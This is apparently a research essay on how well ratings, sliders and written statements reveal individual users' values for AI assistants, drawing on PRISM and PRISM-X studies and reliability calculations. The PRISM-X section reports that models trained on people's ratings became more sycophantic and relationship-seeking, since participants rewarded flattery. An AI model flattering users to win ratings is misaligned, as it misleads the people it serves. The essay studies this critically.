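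The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the €90, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning anything. This person means both answers, so the model of choice in which each option has one fixed utility doesn't fit them, and it makes little sense to ask which answer gives the true utility.

Importance sliders and ratings may differ in a similar way. A person who sets a slider for safety thinks about safety alone and gives up nothing by setting it high. When the same person rates four responses, they may have to accept a duller answer to get a safer one. If they decide how to make that trade-off only when they face it, the slider could not have recorded their decision.

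But the reasons PRISM's participants gave for their choices were fairly stable, which suggests that people don't make up their preferences from nothing each time. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into random halves, the reasons from the two halves correlated at between 0.55 and 0.76, depending on the quality. Some of that stability comes from people who give high scores to everything, but the correlations were still between 0.29 and 0.54 for how each person scored the reasons relative to one another.

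This counts against the extreme version of Slovic's view but not the moderate one. Preference reversals are predictable, and a person who overprices long-shot bets today will probably do it again next week. People's answers can therefore be stable when a question is asked one way and still disagree with their answers when it is asked another way. A better test would question the same people in both formats several times, to see whether their answers differ more between formats than within each.

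### One answer for every occasion

A person may also have settled preferences that depend on the request. Tomasz wants short answers for the bakery and full ones about his mother's tablets, so no single setting on a brevity slider will always match what he wants.

Ratings in PRISM did depend on the request. People gave length 1.7 points more weight when discussing something controversial than in conversations on no set topic, and about one point more when discussing something important to them. That weight also rose by 1.4 points with each standard deviation increase in the length of their prompt. On controversial topics, people marked responses down less for refusal language, perhaps because more of them think an AI shouldn't take sides there.

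These shifts are averages across all participants, and a shift that everyone shares doesn't hide the differences between people. If everyone rewards length more on controversial topics, those who like long answers most will still reward them most. Context would hide the differences if people asked about different things, so that someone who always writes long prompts looked like someone who loves long answers. Chen and colleagues checked this and found that allowing for context barely changed their estimate of how much people differ in the weight they give to length.

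Context would also matter if each person's weights shifted in their own way between conversations, and the evidence for this is stronger. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length varied about as much between one person's conversations as between people, though some of the variation within a person could come from changing their mind or rating carelessly rather than responding to the topic. If the two kinds of variation are independent and equally large, even a perfect report of someone's average weight would correlate at only about 0.71 with their weight in any given conversation. The weight on coherence varied more between a person's conversations, and the same calculation gives about 0.53.

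Allowing only one answer per quality limits how well people can describe their own ratings, but not severely, so context alone is unlikely to explain why the sliders did so badly. If context does matter, people who state separate wishes for separate kinds of request should describe their ratings better than people who state one wish for everything. This could be tested, but PRISM's survey had no questions about separate kinds of request.

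### Preferences that resist wording

Some preferences may be real and stable but hard to put into words. Many readers can tell that a story is gripping but can't say why. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's preference is like this.

Researchers gathered 2.8 million texts and what people in each field had decided about them: whether a conference accepted a paper, whether maintainers merged a piece of code, how many readers upvoted a joke. They then compared how well different models predicted those decisions.

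One model is limited to criteria that someone could write down. To find these criteria, Spangher and colleagues used automated methods that look at examples with their outcomes and propose what the successful texts have in common, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning". A language model scores each text on each criterion, and another model combines the scores with the results of simple programs that check things like whether the code's tests pass. The other model, called the full model, trains directly on the texts and the decisions, so it can pick up any pattern that helps predict the decisions, whether or not anyone has a name for it. The difference in accuracy between the two is the articulability gap.

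Accuracy here is the probability that a model scores a successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on stories in the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The gap of 0.127 is 43% of the full model's 0.292 improvement over guessing.

| Field | Example of a decision | Articulability gap, as a share of predictable preference |
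|---|---|---|
| Peer review | a conference accepts a paper | 39% |
| Creative writing | readers upvote a story | 39% |
| Humour | readers upvote a joke | 15% |
| Code | maintainers merge a change | 14% |
| Public comments on regulations | an agency responds to a comment | 14% |
| Mathematics | the asker accepts an answer | 12% |
| Press releases | a news outlet picks up the story | 11% |

In most of these fields, written criteria capture most of what a model can predict. This is true even of humour, which Spangher and colleagues had expected to be among the hardest to put into words.

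Spangher and colleagues tested whether better descriptions could close the gap. They tried better prompts and stronger judges, and estimated how much value remained in undiscovered criteria from how often the last round of searching still turned up new ones. They report that none of this closes the gaps overall, but a longer search helped a lot in one of their tasks. For jokes that a television show's staff picked as winners, the first set of criteria scored 0.529, barely above guessing, while the full model scored 0.732. Further searching raised the criteria's score to 0.703, so most of that gap came from criteria that could be put into words but had not yet been found.

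The two largest gaps, in peer review and creative writing, are also among the least certain. The peer review figure averages three tasks. Spangher and colleagues note that more searching could still narrow the gap for two of them, spotlight selections and citations, and they don't treat the gap for the third, paper acceptance, as settled. They give a similar warning about the number of followers a story attracts in creative writing. No expert in any of these fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might have supplied criteria that the automated search missed.

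People can sometimes name what the full model picks up. Two people read texts that the full model had scored much higher than the criteria had, and they noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, but often struggled to describe these properties further. When the two models ranked machine-written stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model leaned towards rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A person could write "voice" in a settings box, but a reader who has only that word may not recognise voice in a text.

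All of this concerns preferences that many people share. Spangher and colleagues combine personal preference and noise in a single term, and the gaps they found tended to be wider when more people took part in the decision. One person's taste might be easier to state than a shared preference (for example, "no puns"), or it might be harder. The study's results make it plausible that even the best possible self-description misses something, but they don't show how much it misses for an individual.

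### Reasons and requests

PRISM's participants described their preferences in two other ways besides the sliders, and both did better.

Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave after each conversation were almost unrelated to the measured features of the text. A reason's standardised association was 0.03 with the feature meant to represent the same quality, 0.05 with length, and 0.55 with the participant's own perception of that quality in the response. The last figure is in line with the strong correlations Kirk and colleagues had reported. Perceptions of the response's other qualities added little.

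In the lens model's terms, people's stated reasons describe their impression of a response but not the cues that produced it. Someone who says "I chose it because it was helpful" can be telling the truth even if a tidy list made the response look helpful. To find out whether lists are influencing the ratings, a researcher has to measure the lists.

One should be careful with the 0.55, though, because participants scored the response and their reasons in the same sitting, in nearly the same words, after they had made their choice. Some may have worked backwards from the choice to a reason. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known 2005 experiment in which people explained choices they had not made.

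Participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback on each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. These requests allow a much harder test, because nobody had asked participants about length and Chen and colleagues could compare the requests with ratings from other conversations. They scored each person by taking the share of conversations in which that person asked for shorter answers and subtracting the share in which they asked for longer ones. They then checked whether the score predicted how much weight the person put on length.

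Requests for shorter answers went with a lower weight on length, even when the score for these requests counted only conversations before the one being predicted. A person who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation would have a weight about 3.5 points lower than a person who had made no requests. Since the average weight was about 5.6, even this person would still reward length a little. Hardly anyone asked that consistently. A difference of one standard deviation in the score, which is typical between people, went with a change of about 0.7 points in the weight.

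Chen and colleagues then used the requests and the seven sliders together to model how much weight people gave to length. The requests kept their effect, and people's relative priorities added nothing detectable. The raw slider scores did add something, mainly because people who said it was important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. Nobody had predicted this result, and it would need to be replicated in other data before one drew much from it.

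The comparison favors the requests, because they were about length and none of the sliders was. It shows that a statement about length predicts the weight on length better than statements about other things do, which is roughly what Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected. It can't show that concrete wording is better in itself, because a survey with a slider for "short answers" might have done just as well. Adding written feedback to a pooled model improved its predictions of held-out choices by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

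Chen and colleagues also measured the requests only roughly. They used rules that search for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail", and had an independent coder read 222 of the texts. About three quarters of the requests the rules flagged were real. But the rules found only an estimated 22% of the requests for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones, because people often ask indirectly, for instance by wanting more examples. Missing most of the requests would usually make an association look weaker than it is, so better detection might strengthen the result. Chen and colleagues warn that it might not, since the rules make different errors for the two kinds of request.

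Requests written just after the ratings had no detectable relation to the weight on length in the same conversation. This is odd, because if people were describing what they had just done, the match should have been closest here. Perhaps people who pick the longest response complain about its length once they have to read it. If so, the requests reflect what people learned from using the models, and the same words written beforehand might have predicted less. Tomasz's statement that answers should be short was as concrete as these requests, but he wrote it before he had seen any answers.

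## How far can ratings and choices be trusted as evidence of values?

People describe their preferences imperfectly, but a developer who learns only from what they rate highly or choose would also get an imperfect picture of their values. Ratings also depend on how long a response is, what else is on the screen and how the researcher asks for the judgement, and the same person may judge the same pair differently a few days later.

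### Length, lists and refusals

Length had the largest feature weight in the model Chen and colleagues fitted, although PRISM's survey never mentioned length. The table compares its weight with some of the others.

| Feature of the response | Did the survey ask about a related quality? | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | no | 5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | yes (helpfulness) | 3.69 |
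| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | no | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | no | 1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as broken-off text | yes (good writing) | 1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | yes (safety) | 0.05 |

The AI model and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven features that stand for survey attributes raised this to 22.6%, adding the five unrelated features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. The remaining three quarters comes from personal taste, content that none of the features measure, and noise.

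The weight on length is surprisingly large, given PRISM's limit of about 50 words per response. Some of it may reflect substance, because in such a short response one more sentence can contain the fact the person needed. From the second turn on, participants compared two responses from the same model to the same message. They still tended to prefer the longer one, but the weight on length was only 1.84 points. Together, the first-turn weights predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Length may have had a larger weight in the first turn because the shortest responses there were often failures by weak models, which people would have marked down whatever their length.

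People can also penalize refusals for different reasons. Some think an assistant should answer whatever an adult asks, so their low ratings express a value. Others want an assistant to refuse dangerous requests but don't think their own request is dangerous. They would also give the refusal a low rating, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that they oppose refusals in general.

### Traits that people rewarded in PRISM-X

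PRISM-X has longer conversations and somewhat newer models than PRISM. Kirk and colleagues ran it in September 2025 with 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries. Each participant completed four trials, three on the kinds of topic used in PRISM and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each trial they typed a prompt, picked the best of four responses, and then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes without knowing which was which.

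All four were versions of Meta's open model, Llama. One was the ordinary version, and another had a description of the participant in its instructions. The other two were trained further on PRISM's ratings, one of them with an added component for the individual's own ratings. After the conversations, participants ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for it. Most of these models were small even for 2025, so the results may not carry over to today's leading assistants.

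Longer opening responses were favoured here too. Each extra 100 characters, about 15 to 20 words, multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57, so a response 100 characters longer than an otherwise equally good one would win about 61% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, score the models' responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. They then estimated how a participant's rating changed with each trait, holding length and the other traits constant. One extra point of specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content, was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher. An extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and an extra point of relationship-seeking, in which a model presents itself as a companion, with one 1.11 points higher. Taking clear positions made no detectable difference. GPT-5.4 scored the responses very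 consistently when it repeated the task, but this doesn't show that a human reader would call the same responses sycophantic.

Few people would object to learning that they reward specific answers, but hardly anyone would ask for *excessive* agreement or *unwarranted* flattery, which is how the scoring instructions defined sycophancy. A person can still mistake flattery for honest encouragement and reward it, because an unearned compliment can feel just like an earned one.

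The same thing can happen with accuracy. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) fact-checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had picked the response with the most mistakes. Another participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. A third asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. These few cases illustrate how much a choice depends on what the person knows or believes, however much they value truth.

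Ratings given early can also miss later harms. Participants in PRISM-X gave their ratings after a few minutes of conversation, which is long enough for an agreeable companion to please them but too short for them to have acted on any bad advice it gave. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic AI made people behave less prosocially, and other research in which repeated exposure to relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. Their own experiment didn't measure these effects.

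Even so, a developer can't assume that a rewarded trait is a bias just because it sounds bad. In PRISM's written comments, 43 people asked for something like a relationship with the AI and 15 rejected the idea. One person wanted the AI to validate their feelings. For the 43, the extra points for relationship-seeking may reflect what they value. Someone who wants a companion and someone who is merely charmed by one could give identical ratings, so the developer would have to describe the pattern to the person and ask whether they want more of it.

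Developers train models on ratings, so it also matters if they mistake a trait that people reward for a value those people hold. The two models trained on PRISM's ratings scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy than the other two, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher on specificity. Participants in PRISM-X then preferred these models, and a developer could easily take that preference as confirmation that the training had captured the participants' values.

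There was also a small feedback effect within conversations. When a model was more sycophantic in one turn, the person tended to be slightly more flattering or agreeable in the next, and the reverse was also true. A person's later messages are therefore not wholly independent evidence of what they wanted at the start, although most people hardly flattered the models at all.

### Ratings, rankings and prices

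PRISM-X asked for the same judgement in several ways, so it also tests whether the format matters. On average, 65% of the methods agreed on which model was best in a given trial. Ratings and willingness to pay matched most often, giving the same best model 72.3% of the time.

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants ranked four conversations and then rated the same four on a slider. When the researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking, its top model matched the top model in the person's own ranking in 68.8% of trials. Across the whole order, the average agreement was 0.57 on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there were no ties, about 4.7 of the six pairs of models were in the same order both times, on average.

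Participants had no time to change their values between the two tasks. Some of the mismatch must come from people who found two models about equally good and had to put one of them first. The rest could come from carelessness, or from the two formats drawing attention to different things, as choosing and pricing do in a preference reversal. PRISM-X can't separate these causes because participants did each task only once.

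Self-consistency is still a useful benchmark for predictions. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's demographic details, written wishes and values, and four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the person's own ratings. GPT-4o therefore got about a third of the way from guessing to the person's agreement with themselves, but only about a fifth of the way from guessing to 100%, the benchmark if people were perfectly consistent.

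The formats agreed far better about the average participant than about individuals. In ratings, rankings and prices alike, the two models trained on ratings came out above the ordinary one, and the model given a description of the participant came last. Over about 2,000 trials, one person's errors in one direction largely cancel another's in the other. An assistant that learns from one person has only that person's errors, which may be too few to cancel out.

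The willingness-to-pay question was meant to make people more careful. In the standard version of the procedure, a person names the most they would pay, the researcher draws a price at random, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than their bid. People do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a good purchase. But PRISM-X's bids were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by exaggerating. Kirk and colleagues recommend that future studies attach real consequences to the choice.

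Behavioural signals agreed least with the other measures. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model a participant wrote to first after reading the opening responses, and how much they wrote to each one. These signals identified the same best model as the explicit judgements only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from four models. They are therefore weak evidence of which model a person prefers, which matters because a company can collect them from every user without asking anything.

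The participants' behaviour isn't enough to show what they "really" want or that their ratings are wrong, because people write to a model for many reasons, such as to correct its misunderstanding or to see whether it will do something silly. The participants also had instructions to talk to every model enough to form an opinion. Cancelling a subscription or coming back the next day would be better evidence, because the person is then choosing whether to have the assistant at all.

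What appeared on the screen also had a small effect on the explicit judgements. The order of the models was random, so each position should have won 25% of the rankings, but the last position won 28.6%. Working models received about 1.7 extra points for each other model in the trial that failed to produce an opening response. Participants were supposed to judge each conversation on its own merits, but to a small extent they were comparing it with the others in the trial.

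People also had trouble judging different qualities of a response separately. When asked which opening response felt most personalised to them, participants named the one they liked best in 79.4% of trials. People may like responses that fit them, or they may assume that a response they like was tailored to them. Several questions about the same response can therefore provide less evidence than their number suggests.

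### The same choice on another day

People might answer more consistently when lives are at stake than when they rate similar chatbots, where little depends on the ratings. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repetition harder to notice.

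One hard case in the second study compared these patients:

- Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week afterwards and is of normal weight.
- Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight.

Patient A got the kidney in 63% of the answers. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often, so it can range from 50% to 100%. Stability averaged 85.8% in this case and was similar in the other two hard cases. In the three easy cases, where one patient was better on most counts, it was at least 99%.

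The measure somewhat overstates stability, because a person who answers at random scores at least 50%. A developer who asks a question once would want to know how often the person would answer differently a second time. If each answer is independent, two answers to the same hard case would differ about one time in five, allowing for how much stability varied between people.

Accidental selections can't explain much of this switching. In the second study, participants had to confirm which patient would get the kidney after each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Switching was more common in cases that participants found difficult or took longer to decide. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found something similar in 2023 with dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, in which 8–20% of participants reversed their judgement.

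Some of this switching could happen even if a person's values were fixed. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks patient A 86% of the time has a utility difference of about 1.8 between the patients. Their weights never change, but the difference is small enough that noise sometimes leads them to pick the other patient. A researcher could ask several times to gauge how strong a preference is, because a person who always gives the same answer probably has a stronger preference than one who switches.

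Boerstler and colleagues found signs of a more troublesome problem, which is that people may have weighed the facts differently from one session to the next. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found significant differences between the models' predictions. But any model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise, so part of the difference would appear even if the person had used the same weights throughout.

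*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a design that could help separate these possibilities. Participants judged kidney patients described by eight facts, and the same six cases appeared twice in every session. A person who answers the same case differently within one session has probably not changed their moral views in between. The rate of switching within sessions therefore estimates the noise, and any additional switching between sessions would suggest that the person's view or mood had changed. Boerstler and colleagues' second study repeated its cases in the same way.

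The same problem affects judgements of AI responses. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ghafouri and colleagues and by Keswani and colleagues as reason to think that human feedback varies partly because people's judgements change between occasions. In a small direct test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses that differed in how an assistant used what it remembered about the user. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

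Most of the problems involved responses that people had called only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one response was "much better". This test is cleaner, but a system that does well on it may still fail on close comparisons, which also come up in ordinary use.

Dropping unstable choices can discard information about how an individual differs from other people. In the kidney studies, people hardly ever changed their choices in cases where nearly everyone agreed, but wavered in the cases that divided them. The stable choices therefore contain almost no information about how one person differs from another. This needn't always be so, because people can hold firm and opposite views on a question such as abortion, but a developer can't assume that the most reliable answers are the most useful for learning about an individual.

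### Standing by an old statement

Written preferences look much more durable. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 participants the text they had written almost two years earlier about how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025.

This is a much easier test than repeating a choice. PRISM-X's participants saw their own words and only had to agree with them, whereas the kidney participants had to arrive at the same answer again without being told what it was. People also like to appear consistent, and many of the statements are so general that almost nobody would disagree. Someone who wrote in 2023 that an AI should be accurate and polite would presumably say so in 2025, even if their idea of a good answer had changed completely.

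Agreeing with a text, like setting a slider, doesn't require people to trade one value off against another. They could therefore keep the same list of values for two years while changing the relative weight they give each one.

After saying whether they still agreed, participants could edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, and 46.8% did. The average edit was 121 characters, or roughly 20 words. Kirk and colleagues describe this as small, but the original statements averaged only about 40 words. Some edits corrected spelling or phrasing, while others relaxed a rule, removed it or limited it to certain situations. Participants could evidently agree that a text "still represents my preferences" and still want to make quite a few changes to it.

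Kirk and colleagues also compared the topics in the old and edited texts. Only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. The edited texts began as copies of the old ones, so we would expect them to be similar. A harder test would be to ask people to write a new statement before seeing the old one. It would also help to show some participants a stranger's statement, because if 80% said that it represented their preferences, 92% for their own would be much less impressive.

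### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two responses doesn't show why the person made it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for such reasons in all 1,500 statements that participants wrote for PRISM in 2023. One of the researchers read every statement and recorded which values the participant asked for or rejected, using a list based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

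Most of these people just asked for facts or accuracy. Those who explained themselves meant quite different things. Some wanted every side of an issue so that they could make up their own minds, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group mentioned scientific methods such as peer review. Others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, which may conflict with deferring to experts.

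Suppose that Tomasz, the baker from earlier sections, and his sister Ewa both ask for truthful answers. He uses "truthful" to mean agreeing with the medical authorities, and she uses it to mean presenting every side. They compare two responses about their mother's tablets, one vague and one that quotes the official leaflet and lists the side effects. Both choose the second, Tomasz because it is official and Ewa because it leaves less out, so an assistant would record identical choices. If they later ask about a disputed diet, Tomasz will want the official guideline and Ewa will also want the views of dissenting doctors. The assistant could not have learned of this difference from their earlier choices.

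More comparisons could eventually distinguish the two, but only if some of them set official advice against a wider range of opinion. Just asking Ewa what she means by "truthful" might also distinguish them.

A single choice also leaves out the conditions people attach to their preferences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it may do if someone asks. One person didn't want abusive language unless the user expressly requested it. Another said an AI should never sound human unless asked to. The survey question invited people to describe how behaviour should differ between contexts, so they might have mentioned fewer conditions without that prompt.

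A model of choices can represent such a rule in the same way as Tomasz's wish for long answers about his family, but it can estimate the weight only if the person has judged responses both with and without the request. Absolute prohibitions are even harder to infer. A participant who wrote that the AI should never recommend anything illegal may never have seen a response that did, and then their ratings would contain no evidence of the rule.

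People also disagreed outright about some traits. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 131 were in favour and 76 against. Of those who mentioned limits on what an AI may say, 106 were in favour and 38 against. Some opponents called such limits censorship, and others had seen a filter block their own harmless fiction. A model that averages everyone's choices would probably match the majority's preferences and serve the minority badly.

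Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale take the persistence of false statements in well-funded models as a sign that current training fails to identify what people want. That doesn't follow, because a company may know that its users want true answers and still be unable to build a model that always gives them. They argue more convincingly that one score for all users can't satisfy people who mean different things by truth.

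The written statements also have gaps. People wrote about 40 words each on whatever came to mind, so they may have left out values they took for granted. The percentages are approximate because two human coders agreed only moderately about which values a statement contained. The coding scheme also had no category for requests about brevity or language style, so the analysis does not show how many of the 1,500 people asked for short answers.

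## How much evidence does it take to learn one person's values?

An assistant can learn one person's values only if people differ in lasting ways and that person has given enough judgements to show how they differ from others. PRISM's participants seem to differ in lasting ways in what they reward. But each had only a handful of conversations, which reveal very little about any one person.

### Lasting differences between people

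Chen and colleagues modeled a person's weight on a feature as the sum of a shared average, a lasting personal difference, and a difference specific to each conversation. They divided each person's ratings by the spread of those ratings, so that someone who uses the whole slider wouldn't seem to have stronger preferences than someone who stays near the middle. On that scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If those differences follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people have a weight between 0.06 and 0.40, and roughly 9% prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses.

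People also differed detectably in the weights they gave to refusals, coherence, numbers and names, and lists and headings. They barely differed in the weight they gave to similarity to the prompt, although its average weight was second only to that of length. Almost everyone wants an answer to the question they asked, so we can learn little about an individual from this weight.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether their method would find lasting differences where none exist. They simulated 100 datasets in which people's weights on length varied between conversations but there were no lasting differences between people. The test statistic never rose above 5.7 there, compared with 103 in the real data. A cruder method that makes fewer assumptions was much less precise, and its 95% interval for the variation in the length weight included zero. The evidence for lasting differences therefore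 depends on the first method's assumptions being roughly right.

### What six conversations reveal

Estimating how much weight a particular person gives each feature is much harder. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights twice, once from each random half of their PRISM conversations. Half of a typical history is three conversations, with about 11 rated responses. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.021 on average across the twelve features, and at 0.018 for length.

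This is consistent with the lasting differences. When Chen and colleagues simulated people who differ as much as their model implies and gave them PRISM's actual conversations, the two halves correlated at only 0.044 for length. If people differed twice as much, the correlation would still be only 0.133.

The correlation between halves estimates the reliability of the weights from one half, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between people. A correlation of 0.044 means that the standard deviation of the noise in an estimate is about 4.7 times that of the real differences. The noise has a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, while the average weight is only 0.23. For a person with exactly the average weight, an estimate from three conversations would wrongly show a dislike of long answers nearly four times in ten.

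Short histories also make it hard to tell which feature decided a choice. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this problem preference attribution in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, and note that a system often has only 5 to 15 pairs from a user. With ten pairs and twelve features, some set of weights will almost always reproduce every choice, even if the person flipped a coin each time, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights are right.

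### How many conversations would be enough?

Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to work out how reliable a test would become if it were longer. If the present amount of evidence has reliability r, then k times as much has reliability

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

and the amount needed to reach a target R is

k = R·(1 − r) / (r·(1 − R))

As an illustration, take the simulated value for length, where three conversations give r = 0.044, and a target of 0.5. Then

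- k = 0.5 × 0.956 / (0.044 × 0.5) ≈ 21.7
- 21.7 × 3 conversations ≈ 65 conversations

Estimating people's weights with a reliability of 0.5 would take about eleven times as many conversations as the typical participant had. That reliability is still modest, since half of the variation in the estimates would be noise, and the estimates would correlate with people's true weights at about 0.71. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 260 conversations.

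The calculation assumes that a person's average weight stays the same, that errors in different conversations are independent, and that each new conversation is as informative as one of PRISM's, with about four rated responses from different models. The last assumption rarely holds in ordinary use of an assistant, because people usually see one response and don't rate it. The result also depends heavily on r. If people differed twice as much as the model implies, about 20 conversations would be enough, but at the observed correlation of 0.018, it would take about 164. Length is also the easiest feature to learn. With the simulated reliabilities for other features, the same target takes about 120 conversations for refusals and 160 for coherence.

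A sensible system would pull a noisy estimate towards the average, and pull harder when the evidence is weaker. Suppose we estimate from Tomasz's six conversations that his weight on length is 10 rating points above the average of 5.6. By the same formula, six conversations have a reliability of about 0.084, so the best guess for his true weight is only 0.84 points above average, or about 6.4. An assistant using that guess would treat him almost exactly like everyone else.

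Knowing how much weight Tomasz truly puts on length might not help much either. People's lasting differences in this weight have a standard deviation of about 4.4 rating points. If Tomasz were one standard deviation above average, he would add 4.4 points more than the average person would for each standard deviation of extra length in a response. That could reverse the order of two responses he likes about equally, but the best and worst responses in a conversation were typically 52 points apart.

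### Predicting the next ranking

Chen and colleagues tested whether any personal information helps predict held-out choices. For the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations, they held out one conversation at a time and predicted which response in each pair the person had rated higher. A pooled model was right in 65.8% of pairs using the features of the text, the AI model that wrote it and its position on the screen. They then added one kind of personal information at a time.

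| Information added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Which AI models the person rated highly in other conversations | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Importance sliders, with other people's perceptions of each model | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
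| The person's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Importance sliders, with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is one extra correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Only the interval for written feedback lies entirely above zero, and even that gain might be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons.

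Adding demographic information can make predictions worse, because the model then has to estimate how much each characteristic changes the weight on each feature. Many of those estimates are mostly noise, which carries over into the predictions. For example, if older participants happened to rate lists slightly higher in the training data, the model would predict slightly higher ratings from other older people too.

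By contrast, Chen and colleagues gained 1.11 points by improving the pooled model, without using any personal information. They replaced the weighted sum with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and so lets the effect of one feature depend on the others. About a third of the gain came from training on pairs of responses instead of ratings, and the rest came from the more flexible model. Developers with data like PRISM's would do better to model what people have in common before modeling individuals.

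These results also bear on whether to watch people or ask them. Chen and colleagues made six direct comparisons between learning from a person's other ratings and learning from their sliders. The ratings were detectably better in only one comparison, mainly because the way the sliders were used there made predictions worse.

The person's own feature weights slightly reduced the squared error of the predicted ratings. They helped predict how far apart the person would rate two responses, but not which one they would rate higher. This could help an assistant decide whether a person feels strongly enough to justify a follow-up question.

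Chen and colleagues tested whether more conversations help by predicting each conversation from only the earlier ones. Predictions did not clearly improve as histories grew to five or more conversations. According to the reliability calculation, this is because an estimate of the length weight is still more than 90% noise after six conversations. The contest therefore shows that these methods can learn little from short histories, but it can't show what they would learn from a year of use.

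On harder pairs, examples of a person's choices have produced larger gains. Ryan and colleagues kept only the PRISM pairs on which five language models disagreed about the better response, and dropped those with nearly equal ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, picked the participant's choice in 54.4% of these pairs with no personal information. Adding selected examples of the same person's earlier choices to the prompt raised this to 57.8%. A written persona inferred from those choices did not help; the rate with it was 53.8%.

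Some of the 3.4-point gain might not come from learning the individual's taste, because any participant's choices would show the model something about what PRISM's participants like in general. A researcher could test this by giving the model another participant's choices and seeing how much of the gain remains.

### Training a model for each person

Predicting a person's rankings is only a step towards giving them better responses. Kirk and colleagues tested the responses themselves in PRISM-X. Two of the four models they tested were trained on PRISM's ratings, one on the pooled ratings alone and the other on the person's own ratings from two years earlier as well as everyone else's.

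Both used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses without first building a separate model to score them. It treats the model's own probabilities as a measure of utility:

u(y) = β · log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability in the generic model, and β controls how far the model in training may move from the generic one. Training applies the Bradley–Terry rule to these utilities and makes the responses people preferred more probable relative to the ones they rejected.

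For the individually tuned version, Kirk and colleagues gave each participant a personal code, a block of learned numbers that takes up as much room in the prompt as ten tokens (words or parts of words). Each code is a weighted mixture of components that all participants share, so a person's few ratings only have to determine the mixture. The quantity to minimise has two parts:

loss = α · (loss with the person's own code) + (1 − α) · (loss with a generic code)

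The generic code captures what participants have in common and is also used for users with no history. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance between personal and shared preferences.

Participants chose among the four opening responses as follows. If the models had been equally good, each would have won 25% of the time.

| Version | Share of first choices | Average opening response |
|---|---|---|
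| Tuned on individual ratings | 31.8% | about 355 characters |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | about 355 characters |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 306 characters |
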